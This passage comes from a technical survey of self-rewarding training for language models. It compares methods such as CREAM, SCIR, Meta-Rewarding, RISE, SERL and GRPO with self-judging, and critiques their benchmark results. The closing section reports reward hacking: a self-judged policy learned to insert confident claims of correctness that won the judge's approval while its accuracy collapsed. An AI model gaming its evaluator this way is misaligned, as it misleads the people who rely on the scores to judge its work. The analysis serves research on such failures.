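$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) = -\,Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P).$$

The first term on the left measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and the second, the entropy of $Q$, is high when the written judge is uncertain. $P$ is held fixed during this step. The loss is 1.05 at $Q = 0.4$ and 0.50 at $Q = 0.8$, where the judges match, and it falls further, to 0.22, at $Q = 1$. Training therefore makes the written judge more certain than its teacher.

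CREAM penalizes confidence because a confident label may be wrong, while SCIR rewards it, partly because two judges could otherwise agree by both assigning 50%. SCIR guards against bad labels by training only on pairs where the judges agree. In the example, the judges favour different answers, so the pair is left out of DPO until they agree. SCIR also recomputes the labels at every step, so better judging can affect the pairs within the same round.

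### Does the agreement help?

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rates, which are statistically corrected for answer length, and the average length of the final answers.

| Source of the preference labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 1,192 |
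| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 1,941 |

SCIR's lead is large, and the length correction makes it unlikely that padding explains all of it. Still, it is concerning that its answers doubled in length from 953 characters. If both judges favor long answers, they will agree, and relying on their agreement will select for length. SCIR includes a length penalty on the judges' preferences, but Zhou and colleagues applied it to this model only in the third round.

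The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B gives a similar result. SCIR raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. With ordinary self-rewarding, that rate peaked at 26.7% after one round and then fell to 24.0%, while the win rate without length control continued to rise to 28.4% and answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

It is less clear how much of SCIR's success comes from consistency. SCIR also differs from the self-rewarding baseline in using pairwise instead of single-answer judging, several judge prompts, randomly chosen pairs and fresh labels at every step. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without the consistency loss, the win rate was 22.7% instead of 24.9%. Without selecting agreed pairs, it was 22.4%. Both are well above the 18.5% at the start of that round, so neither component was essential to its gain. However, these runs started from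 a model already trained with two rounds of full SCIR, which could hide a larger effect.

The best support for this idea comes from RewardBench, where labels were more accurate when the written verdict and the implicit reward agreed than when either judge was used alone. This also held for the model trained by ordinary self-rewarding, so filtering by agreement could be worth trying without the rest of the method.

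### A score from a single word

Whole-number scores cause a more basic problem. If a small model gives nearly every answer a 4, its scores can't rank them. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose asking the model whether an answer is good and measuring how strongly it leans towards "Yes". They call the method implicit preference optimization, but it does not use DPO's implicit reward.

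The judge prompt contains the question, one answer and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" as the first word, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

$$s(y) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}.$$

In one of their examples, the model must write a function for the Fibonacci numbers. A correct program scores 0.67, while a version with an extra line that wrongly returns 2 for the second number scores 0.35. On a five-point scale, a small model could easily have given both a 4. Lee and colleagues' probability-weighted ratings use the same idea, that a model's probabilities contain finer distinctions than the word it chooses.

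Garg and colleagues tested the score on RewardBench using the released models, without further training. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, averaged over chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Judge | Probability of "Yes" | Written score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 71.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 31.9 |
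| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1 | 17.4 |

The figures in the right-hand column are so low because ties count as mistakes. Mistral scored 17.4%, but the other 82.6% of pairs include ties as well as wrong rankings. In Zhou and colleagues' test, which excluded ties, written scores from another version of Mistral-7B-Instruct were right about 60% of the time. The two tests differ in several ways, but comparing 78% with roughly 60% probably gives a fairer estimate of the improvement in accuracy. The rest of the gap reflects ties, which a self-rewarding loop would have discarded. Losing those pairs still matters, because a loop learns little from only a few pairs.

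The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked. Garg and colleagues wrote a separate question for each kind of task. When they gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct questions meant for other categories, its average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. In mathematics it fell from 56.2% to 21.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wrong question reversed most of the labels. An operator who uses this score needs to sort prompts reliably and test each question on pairs with known preferences.

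A model may also achieve high accuracy for the wrong reason. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 88.1% on the mathematics pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter one scored 55.0%. The smaller model is unlikely to be much better at checking mathematics, and may instead be responding to some difference in style between the right and wrong solutions.

Garg and colleagues then used the "Yes" score for one round of DPO on 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. This raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4. (They print the starting average as 53.5, but that does not match the five scores they list.) Training on labels from a strong external reward model gave 53.1, and training on written self-assigned scores gave 48.0. Each benchmark had only 500 questions and each model was trained only once, so the 1.3-point lead over the external reward model could well be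 noise, though the 6.4-point lead over written scores is more convincing.

The experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama is much weaker evidence. The trained model scored 3.8% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, so it mostly failed to answer in the required form. All the training stopped after one round, so nobody knows whether the "Yes" score stays accurate after a model is repeatedly trained on it.

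### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Even a perfectly accurate judge can run out of useful pairs, because as the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from CREAM's, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. This would fit the drop in usable pairs in the original method's second round.

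The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start of a round. The bracket sets the direction of the update. It is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. Each log-probability is a sum over the words of the answer, so if both answers open with the same two sentences, the terms for those words are identical and cancel. Matching sentences later in the answers only nearly cancel, because the text before them differs. In the original method's two lists of photography tips, most of the text contributes almost nothing, and the update comes mainly from the named apps and the closing encouragement.

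Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most $K\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's representations of the two answers and $K$ is some finite constant. As the representations converge, the bound goes to zero and so does the gradient. The proof assumes that every answer corresponds to exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with it. In practice, common optimizers rescale small gradients, so the harm may come less from learning stopping than from noise making up more of each update.

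### Borrowing from the past and the future

Temporal self-rewarding restores the contrast by taking the two answers from different models. In each round, for every prompt:

1. The current model and the initial model, as it stood after the seed stage, each write seven answers. The current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's best answer is chosen. The lowest-scoring answer from either model is rejected.
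3. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The current model grades those too.
4. If the temporary model's best answer scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Suppose the current model's answers score between 3 and 4. Ordinary self-rewarding would train it to prefer an answer scoring 4 over one scoring 3. If the initial model's worst answer scores 1 and the temporary model's best scores 5, the final pair has a chosen answer scoring 5 and a rejected answer scoring 1.

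The older answers may also make the labels more accurate. If training has improved the model, an answer from before it is likely to be worse, however the judge scores it. But if training has made the model worse, the older answer may be better and the label may be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs ordinary self-rewarding to yield at least some improvement.

Each round of the temporal method requires two DPO runs, so the paper compares two temporal rounds with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. This equalizes the number of training runs, but not necessarily the compute used to generate and grade answers. At 5,000 prompts per round, the two temporal rounds need 210,000 answers in total, while the four ordinary rounds need 140,000, assuming they also draw seven answers per prompt. The temporal method also requires keeping the initial model and running it in every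 round.

An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B measures what the temporary model adds. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the figures are not directly comparable with the original paper's.

| Method | DPO runs | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed training only | 0 | 5.96 | 8.73 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| Rejected answers from the initial model | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
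| Full temporal method | 4 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in win rate comes from the older rejected answers. Halfway through, after two DPO runs, the simpler version that adds only these answers was slightly ahead of the full method on win rate, at 19.7% against 19.1%. The full method has a small advantage on the other two measures, but the Arena-Hard difference is within the reported uncertainty. The simpler version looks like the better starting point because it doesn't require training an extra model.

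With older rejected answers, DPO can also learn length more easily than quality if the chosen answers are regularly longer. The initial model's answers averaged 1,324 characters on AlpacaEval, while the final model's averaged 2,063. The length-controlled results suggest that length is not the main source of the gain, but Wang and colleagues did not test how much it contributes.

The method's advantage also varies with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, its length-controlled win rate was 34.0%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 38.7% and 35.6%, and the uncorrected win rates differed by less than one percentage point. On Llama 3.2 3B, both methods reached only about 3.4% with length control. These are the best results from any round, so they may slightly overstate the performance of both methods.

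### Which remedy for which problem

No published experiment seems to compare these four methods on the same model and prompts. CREAM's results are mostly accuracy on multiple-choice questions, SCIR's and the temporal method's are mostly win rates in chat, and implicit preference optimization has been tested for only one round. The best way to choose among them is therefore by the problem each one addresses.

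| Symptom | How to check for it | What to try first | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most answers get the same score | Count the prompts that yield a pair | Probability of "Yes", with a question tested for each kind of task | Mistral 7B, one round |
| Accuracy rises, then falls over several rounds | Track held-out accuracy and agreement with the previous model | CREAM's soft labels | Llama 3, about 8B, five rounds |
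| Written verdicts and implicit rewards conflict | Compare both with human labels on the same pairs | Keep only agreed pairs, then consider full SCIR | Mistral 7B, three rounds |
| Chosen and rejected answers become hard to tell apart | Have an outside model score the gap in each round | Rejected answers from the initial model | Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds |

Checking both signals against human labels should come first. If the written judge is near chance and the implicit reward is not, as with Mistral-7B, ranking by the implicit reward makes more sense than reconciling the two. If both are near chance, none of these methods can supply the missing information, and an external reward model is the safer choice. This is probably true of many models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, for which there is no convincing result here.

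Models of 7 to 13 billion parameters have the most to gain from these remedies, because they can often rank answers better than chance but not reliably enough to keep plain self-rewarding stable. At 70 billion parameters, plain self-rewarding with written scores raised Llama 3.1's length-controlled win rate from 20.0% to 35.6%, and the temporal method added only three more points. For a model of that size, it is reasonable to start with the plain loop and add a remedy only when one of the symptoms appears.

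## Training the model to judge better

In the original loop, DPO trains the model only on pairs of answers, so the small improvements in its grading from round to round are a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the stalling of such loops to this lack of direct training in grading. If the answers improve and the judge doesn't, progress soon levels off, or the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

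The proposed remedy gives the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own gradings of the same answer and decides which applies the rubric more accurately. The better and worse gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the judge on these pairs just as it trains the policy on pairs of answers. All three roles use the same weights.

### From eleven gradings to one pair

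The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the original method's evaluation examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times with the original five-point rubric, for a total of about 385,000 gradings. In early tests, grading each answer more than 11 times did not improve agreement with human rankings.

The average scores rank the answers, as before. The individual gradings supply the new training data for the judge:

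1. For each prompt, the procedure picks the answer whose 11 scores vary the most. If every grading gave an answer 4 points, there would be little to choose between them.
2. The meta-judge compares the gradings of that answer two at a time. It sees the question, the answer, the rubric and both gradings, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. Eleven gradings form 55 pairs, and it compares each pair in both orders.
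3. The procedure weights the wins to correct for position and converts them into a rating for each grading.
4. The grading with the highest rating becomes the chosen one, and the grading with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

The position weights are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total wins of gradings shown first and second. If the meta-judge picks the first grading 68% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.32 and a win from second place counts 0.68.

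The weights matter mainly when one of the two orders produces a tie or an unreadable verdict, because asking in both orders already removes most of the position bias. If the meta-judge picks whichever grading comes first in both orders, each grading gets one win from first place, worth 0.32 in this example, so they score equally whatever the weights are.

The ratings are Elo scores, named after the system used in chess. They come from the same Bradley-Terry model as DPO. If $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of wins of grading $m$ over grading $n$, the ratings $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximize

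$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

Since every grading meets every other one, the resulting order should usually be close to a simple count of weighted wins.

The meta-judge also tends to prefer longer gradings, so the researchers discarded pairs whose chosen grading exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. They then used DPO to train the model on answer pairs and grading pairs together in the first two of the four rounds, and on answer pairs alone in the last two.

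### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Meta-Rewarding also changes how it pairs answers, to stop them from growing longer each round. The original rule pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. The new rule chooses the shortest of the answers scored near the top and rejects the longest of those scored near the bottom.

A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how wide these two groups are. With highest score $S_{\max}$ and lowest score $S_{\min}$, an answer with score $s$ belongs to the top group if

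$$s \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min}$$

and to the bottom group if

$$s \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\, S_{\max}.$$

In an invented example with $\rho = 0.4$ and seven answers scored from 3.8 to 4.8, the top group runs from 4.4 to 4.8 and the bottom group from 3.8 to 4.2.

| Answer | Average score | Length (characters) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top |
| B | 4.6 | 1,900 | Top |
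| C | 4.5 | 1,500 | Top, shortest: chosen |
| D | 4.3 | 1,700 | Neither |
| E | 4.1 | 2,300 | Bottom, longest: rejected |
| F | 4.0 | 1,200 | Bottom |
| G | 3.8 | 900 | Bottom |

The original rule would pair A with G and so reward an answer almost three times as long as the rejected one. The new rule pairs C with E, and the chosen answer is now the shorter one. However, the difference in quality is smaller, with scores 0.4 apart instead of 1.0. In general, the rule guarantees a gap of only $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, which is 0.2 here. Above $\rho = 0.5$ the groups overlap, and the rejected answer could have the higher score.

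In the first round, the researchers set $\rho$ to 0, which turns the rule off, and instead dropped pairs whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters. For Meta-Rewarding, they then used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. For comparison, they also ran ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting model, with $\rho$ at 0 for the first three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth.

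Even so, the comparison run's answers stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters on AlpacaEval in the first three rounds. The steep growth seen with Llama 2 did not recur, although the length rule was switched off. Meta-Rewarding needed much stronger length control. In the fourth round, its answers would have grown from 2,064 to 2,212 characters with $\rho = 0$, while $\rho = 0.4$ reduced them to 2,003. Training the judge may have strengthened its preference for long answers, which the length rule then had to offset.

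Too much length control can lower the uncorrected win rate. With $\rho = 0.3$ in the fourth round, ordinary self-rewarding produced answers of 1,806 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose slightly, to 35.8%, but its uncorrected win rate fell from 34.6% to 32.0%. A cruder method, which dropped pairs with a chosen answer over 2,500 characters, lowered both rates.

### What it added to the answers

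The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 22.9% before any of this training, so the full gain is 16.5 points. The researchers measured 24.6% for the same model in their own setup, which would make the gain 14.9 points. Ordinary self-rewarding accounts for most of the gain. The meta-judge added at most about four points, the difference in the last round.

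After the third round, Meta-Rewarding was ahead by only 0.6 points. Most of that difference appeared in the fourth round, when neither method trained the judge. Training the judge in earlier rounds may have helped only then, but the two runs also used different values of $\rho$, which could explain the difference. It could also be due to chance, since a win rate near 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

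The Arena-Hard results give weaker support. Meta-Rewarding finished ahead of ordinary self-rewarding, 29.1% to 27.3%, but the difference is within the reported uncertainty. One round earlier, ordinary self-rewarding was slightly ahead, 28.2% to 27.6%.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial independent check, rerunning both methods on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 54.7% with Meta-Rewarding and fell to 51.3% with ordinary self-rewarding. The 3.4-point difference is close to the one on Llama 3, but Ou and colleagues had removed the evaluation examples from both methods, so neither ran as designed. They also compared each method's summaries and stories with those of their own model. Meta-Rewarding did about as well as ordinary self-rewarding on summaries and slightly worse on stories.

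The model's own judgments compared well with those of external reward models. When Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, chose the answer pairs in the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged its own answers. The researchers suspect that Starling-RM-34B favoured long answers. SPPO, a similar iterative method whose external reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8% from the same starting model.

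### Did the judging improve?

The researchers tested the judge directly in three ways, because better answers do not prove that the judge improved. The first two tests also measured the effect of the seed data on this model. For self-chosen pairs, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. For GPT-4-chosen pairs, the judge had to match a preference GPT-4 had already stated. The third test used the human rankings in Open Assistant. The figures are percentages of agreement, with a tie counted as half.

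| Judge | Self-chosen pairs | GPT-4-chosen pairs | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.80 | 55.95 | 62.81 |
| After seed training | 61.66 | 51.48 | 63.20 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 54.89 | 52.67 | 64.14 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 64.44 | 52.97 | 61.48 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 61.57 | 55.05 | 66.64 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 64.50 | 57.44 | 62.96 |

On self-chosen pairs, the test closest to what the loop requires of a judge, Meta-Rewarding and ordinary self-rewarding finished level. The paper emphasizes the second round, where Meta-Rewarding was well ahead, by 12 points excluding ties. But by then ordinary self-rewarding was doing worse than after seed training, and Meta-Rewarding's judge was no better than before its two rounds of judge training. It improved later, in the rounds that trained only on answers, and ordinary self-rewarding improved even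 more in those rounds. If anything, this supports the original idea that learning to answer can improve judging.

Meta-Rewarding finished 4.5 points ahead on GPT-4-chosen pairs, a difference of about eight of the test's 170 pairs. Its gain over Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any training is two or three pairs.

Agreement with the human rankings rose to 66.6% after the second round but fell back to its starting level by the fourth. The researchers attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the judge improved little at grading answers it had not written.

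So the evidence that the meta-judge produced a better judge is weak, although the evidence that the whole method produced better answers is fairly good. The training may have helped in ways these small tests could not detect. It may also have helped for another reason, such as extra training on written reasoning about quality being useful in itself. A run with randomly labelled grading pairs would help separate these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

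### How the meta-judge went wrong

When two gradings of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second. Higher scores can't have been more accurate that often. The procedure selects answers whose scores vary, and if the right score is near the average, the higher of two gradings should be closer to it about half the time.

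In the second round, the meta-judge nearly always preferred the grading with the higher score, so its verdict added almost no information beyond the scores. Training on these pairs with DPO therefore taught the judge to give higher scores. Its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds.

Adding the same amount to every score would not change any ranking if the scale had no maximum, but this one ends at 5. If the judge raises two answers from 3.8 and 4.8 by 0.6 points each, the better one reaches the maximum and the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6. Although the rubric calls for whole numbers, the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, which preserve some distinctions near the top.

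Position bias grew as well. The meta-judge picked the first grading in 43.9% of comparisons in the first round and 68.1% in the second. When both gradings had the same score, the share rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. The reasoning in a grading should matter most in these comparisons, because the scores are tied, but by the second round the meta-judge was deciding most of them by position. The researchers say this bias prevented further improvement in the third round, and from then on they trained only on answers.

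Adding a meta-judge lets the loop train the judge, but the meta-judge now has the problem the judge had before. Nothing in the loop trains it, and it changes only as a side effect of training the model's other roles. A fourth role to judge the meta-judge would have the same problem.

Both failures are easy to detect without human labels. An operator can count how often the meta-judge picks the higher score and how often it picks the first position, and stop judge training when either share moves far from one half. It might also help to balance the grading pairs so that the chosen grading has the lower score in about half of them. The researchers do not report trying this.

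### RISE and judging with known labels

Another way to train a judge is to use comparisons whose right answer is already known. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in the RISE project, described in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They took questions with a better and a worse answer from existing preference datasets and PRM800K, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base in two stages to compare the answers.

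First, GPT-4o compared each pair of answers in both orders and explained its verdicts step by step. If it picked the labelled answer both times, its explanation became an example for supervised fine-tuning. This stage mainly teaches the form of a good judgment. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote six judgments of each pair that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. DPO then trained the model on these judgments, using those with the right verdict as chosen responses and those with the wrong verdict as rejected ones.

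The pairs in the second stage resemble Meta-Rewarding's because in both, the model learns to prefer some of its own judgments to others. In RISE, however, a label decides which judgment is better, so a generous or long-winded judgment is preferred only if it is right. Yu and colleagues also balanced the data so that the better answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one.

With about 20,000 examples in each stage, the judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the developer's chat version. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 87.7, and DPO applied directly to the chat version gave 91.8, so almost all of the improvement came from DPO on the hard comparisons.

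Yu and colleagues also claim that learning to judge improves a model in general. Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and chat, their judge averaged 83.4 and the chat version 83.1. A model can therefore become a strong judge without losing its other abilities. It is unclear whether learning to judge produced these scores, because about a fifth of the training data was ordinary chat and the paper doesn't compare the judge with a model trained on that part alone. The small lead also comes mostly from two tests of knowledge in Chinese, and the judge was slightly behind in school mathematics and on MMLU.

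Yu and colleagues aim to make RISE self-rewarding, but it isn't yet, because the judge they used in training ranked answers from a separate internal model instead of its own. That model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark, rose from 7.20 to 7.60 out of 10, compared with 7.40 when GPT-4o ranked the answers. They add that the judge is less reliable on open-ended questions and when it scores a single answer, as the original self-rewarding loop requires.

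### Training both roles at once

Later methods use reinforcement learning to train one model both to answer and to judge in the same run. They differ in where the judge's training signal comes from.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use outside preference data in *URPO*. The model scores several answers whose ranking is known, and its reward is Kendall's tau between its own ranking and the known one. For the first 100 steps, it trains only on these rankings and on reasoning problems with checkable solutions. After that, it also trains on open-ended prompts, using its scores for its own answers as the reward.

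Lu and colleagues object to Meta-Rewarding's reliance on self-generated data, arguing that only outside data keeps the reward independent of the model's biases. Their best evidence is a run on Qwen2.5-7B without any preference data, which scored 62.4 on RewardBench, only slightly above the untrained base model's 57.2. With preference data, the score was about 85, and a separate judge trained only on preferences scored 83.6. The run started from a base model, as Lu and colleagues note, while Meta-Rewarding started from a chat model that could already judge to some extent.

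The paper's abstract reports a RewardBench score of 85.15 and an AlpacaEval score of 44.84, but they come from different runs. The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended prompts, so it never used its own scores as a reward. A run with open-ended prompts but no reasoning problems scored 84.70 on RewardBench. Self-scoring therefore seems compatible with good judging, but nearly all of the improvement in judging came from the preference data.

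SERL, by contrast, uses no outside labels. The model compares its own answers to a prompt two at a time, with half of the comparisons in each order, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The wins also rank the answers, and the judge gets a reward of 1 for each comparison that agrees with the ranking and −1 for each that does not. Ou and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% after a few dozen training steps.

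This is majority voting applied to judgments, and it has the same weakness of reinforcing shared biases. Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in seven comparisons out of ten, whatever its quality. The overall ranking will then tend to follow length, and training will reward those seven comparisons and push the judge towards choosing the longer answer every time. To limit this bias, SERL counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives more credit to shorter winners, but it has no such check on other shared biases.

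Researchers can use math problems to train each role separately and see what carries over to the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve problems and others only to say whether their own solutions were right, using known answers to set the reward in both cases. The table gives each model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions and its average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks.

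| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably improve their judging. The smallest model barely changed, the middle one got worse, and the largest improved nearly as much as it did from training on judging. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill does not carry over, which is too strong for the largest model. Models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues also report that training on judging before solving and alternating between the two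 tasks both worked better than training on solving alone.

These results favour training the judge directly instead of waiting for it to improve as a side effect. But every judgment in this training had a true label, and those labels contain the same information about correct solutions that the other models received as a reward for solving. The resulting improvement in answers is much less surprising than it would be if the labels came from a meta-judge instead of known solutions.

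## Using the model's own judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning

In the original loop, the model writes and grades thousands of answers before DPO changes any weights, so by the end of a round it is learning from answers that an older version of itself wrote. Online reinforcement learning shortens this cycle to a single training step. The current model writes a small batch of answers, a judge scores them, and the scores are used to update the weights before the model writes the next batch.

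The judge has to score answers throughout training, which takes a lot of time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter judge that outputs only a probability. Scoring 256 answers still took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step. They estimate that a judge that writes several long critiques per answer would need 10 to 100 times as much text generation.

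The larger risk is that training optimizes the policy against the same judge for hundreds of steps. If the judge gives some turn of phrase undeserved points, the policy can learn to use it more and more within a single run.

### One group of answers in GRPO

The experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

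$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a judge accepts two of four answers, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two accepted answers more likely and the other two less likely.

To limit the size of each change, GRPO maximizes

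$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token earns nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%. With a negative advantage, the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%.

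GRPO uses the answers that a preference pair leaves out. The four answers about tomato seedlings, with average scores of 4.67, 3.67, 2.67 and 2.33, would get advantages of about +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the judge gives the answers nearly equal scores. Rewards of 0.82, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, although a gap of 0.02 may be noise. Several of the experiments therefore subtract the average but skip the division, which leaves advantages of only ±0.01. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group has no effect on training, with or without the division.

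### A frozen copy or the current model

In a self-judging run, the judge can be a frozen copy of the starting model, as in direct RLAIF, or the model being trained can grade its own answers, as in SERL and URPO.

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge because it keeps the feedback stable throughout training. They also argue that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad ones than at writing good ones, so the starting model can still be a useful judge after the policy has improved. A frozen judge also makes the reward curve easier to interpret. If the average reward rises, the answers must have changed, whereas with a judge that is updated during training, the grading may have become more lenient.

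Using the current model as the judge may let its judging improve along with its answers, which is the argument Yuan and colleagues made against frozen reward models. It also avoids keeping a second set of weights in memory.

A live judge may become more generous as the model trains on its own approval. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, adding the same number of points to every answer does harm only when scores bunch up at the top of the scale, as they did in Meta-Rewarding. Favouring some kinds of answer over others is more dangerous, and a judge can do this whether or not it is live.

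*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) compared the two directly by training Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The judge's prompt contained the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "Yes", which is close to the score Garg and colleagues used for one round of DPO.

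With the current model as judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% across six runs and closely tracked the accuracy achieved by training on the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as judge worked about equally well. Rentschler and Roberts infer that this training has little effect on the model's ability to judge.

That reading is reasonable for this task, but the task is easy for the model. A base model that starts at 30% and passes 90% after a short run could probably already do most of the mathematics and had to learn to finish its solutions in the required format. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so matching the true answers here is weaker evidence of good judging than it first appears. On harder problems, where the judge's accuracy matters more, a live judge and a frozen one might still produce different results.

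### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts then let the self-judged run continue long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy had learned to make confident statements because the judge tended to agree with them.

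This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose all four answers to a problem are wrong, but one happens to end with an emphatic claim that it is right. If the judge gives that answer a 60% chance of being correct and the others 40%, the logarithmic rewards are −0.51 and −0.92. That answer's advantage is +0.30, and each of the others gets −0.10. Training makes such claims more likely in the next group, even though all four answers were wrong.

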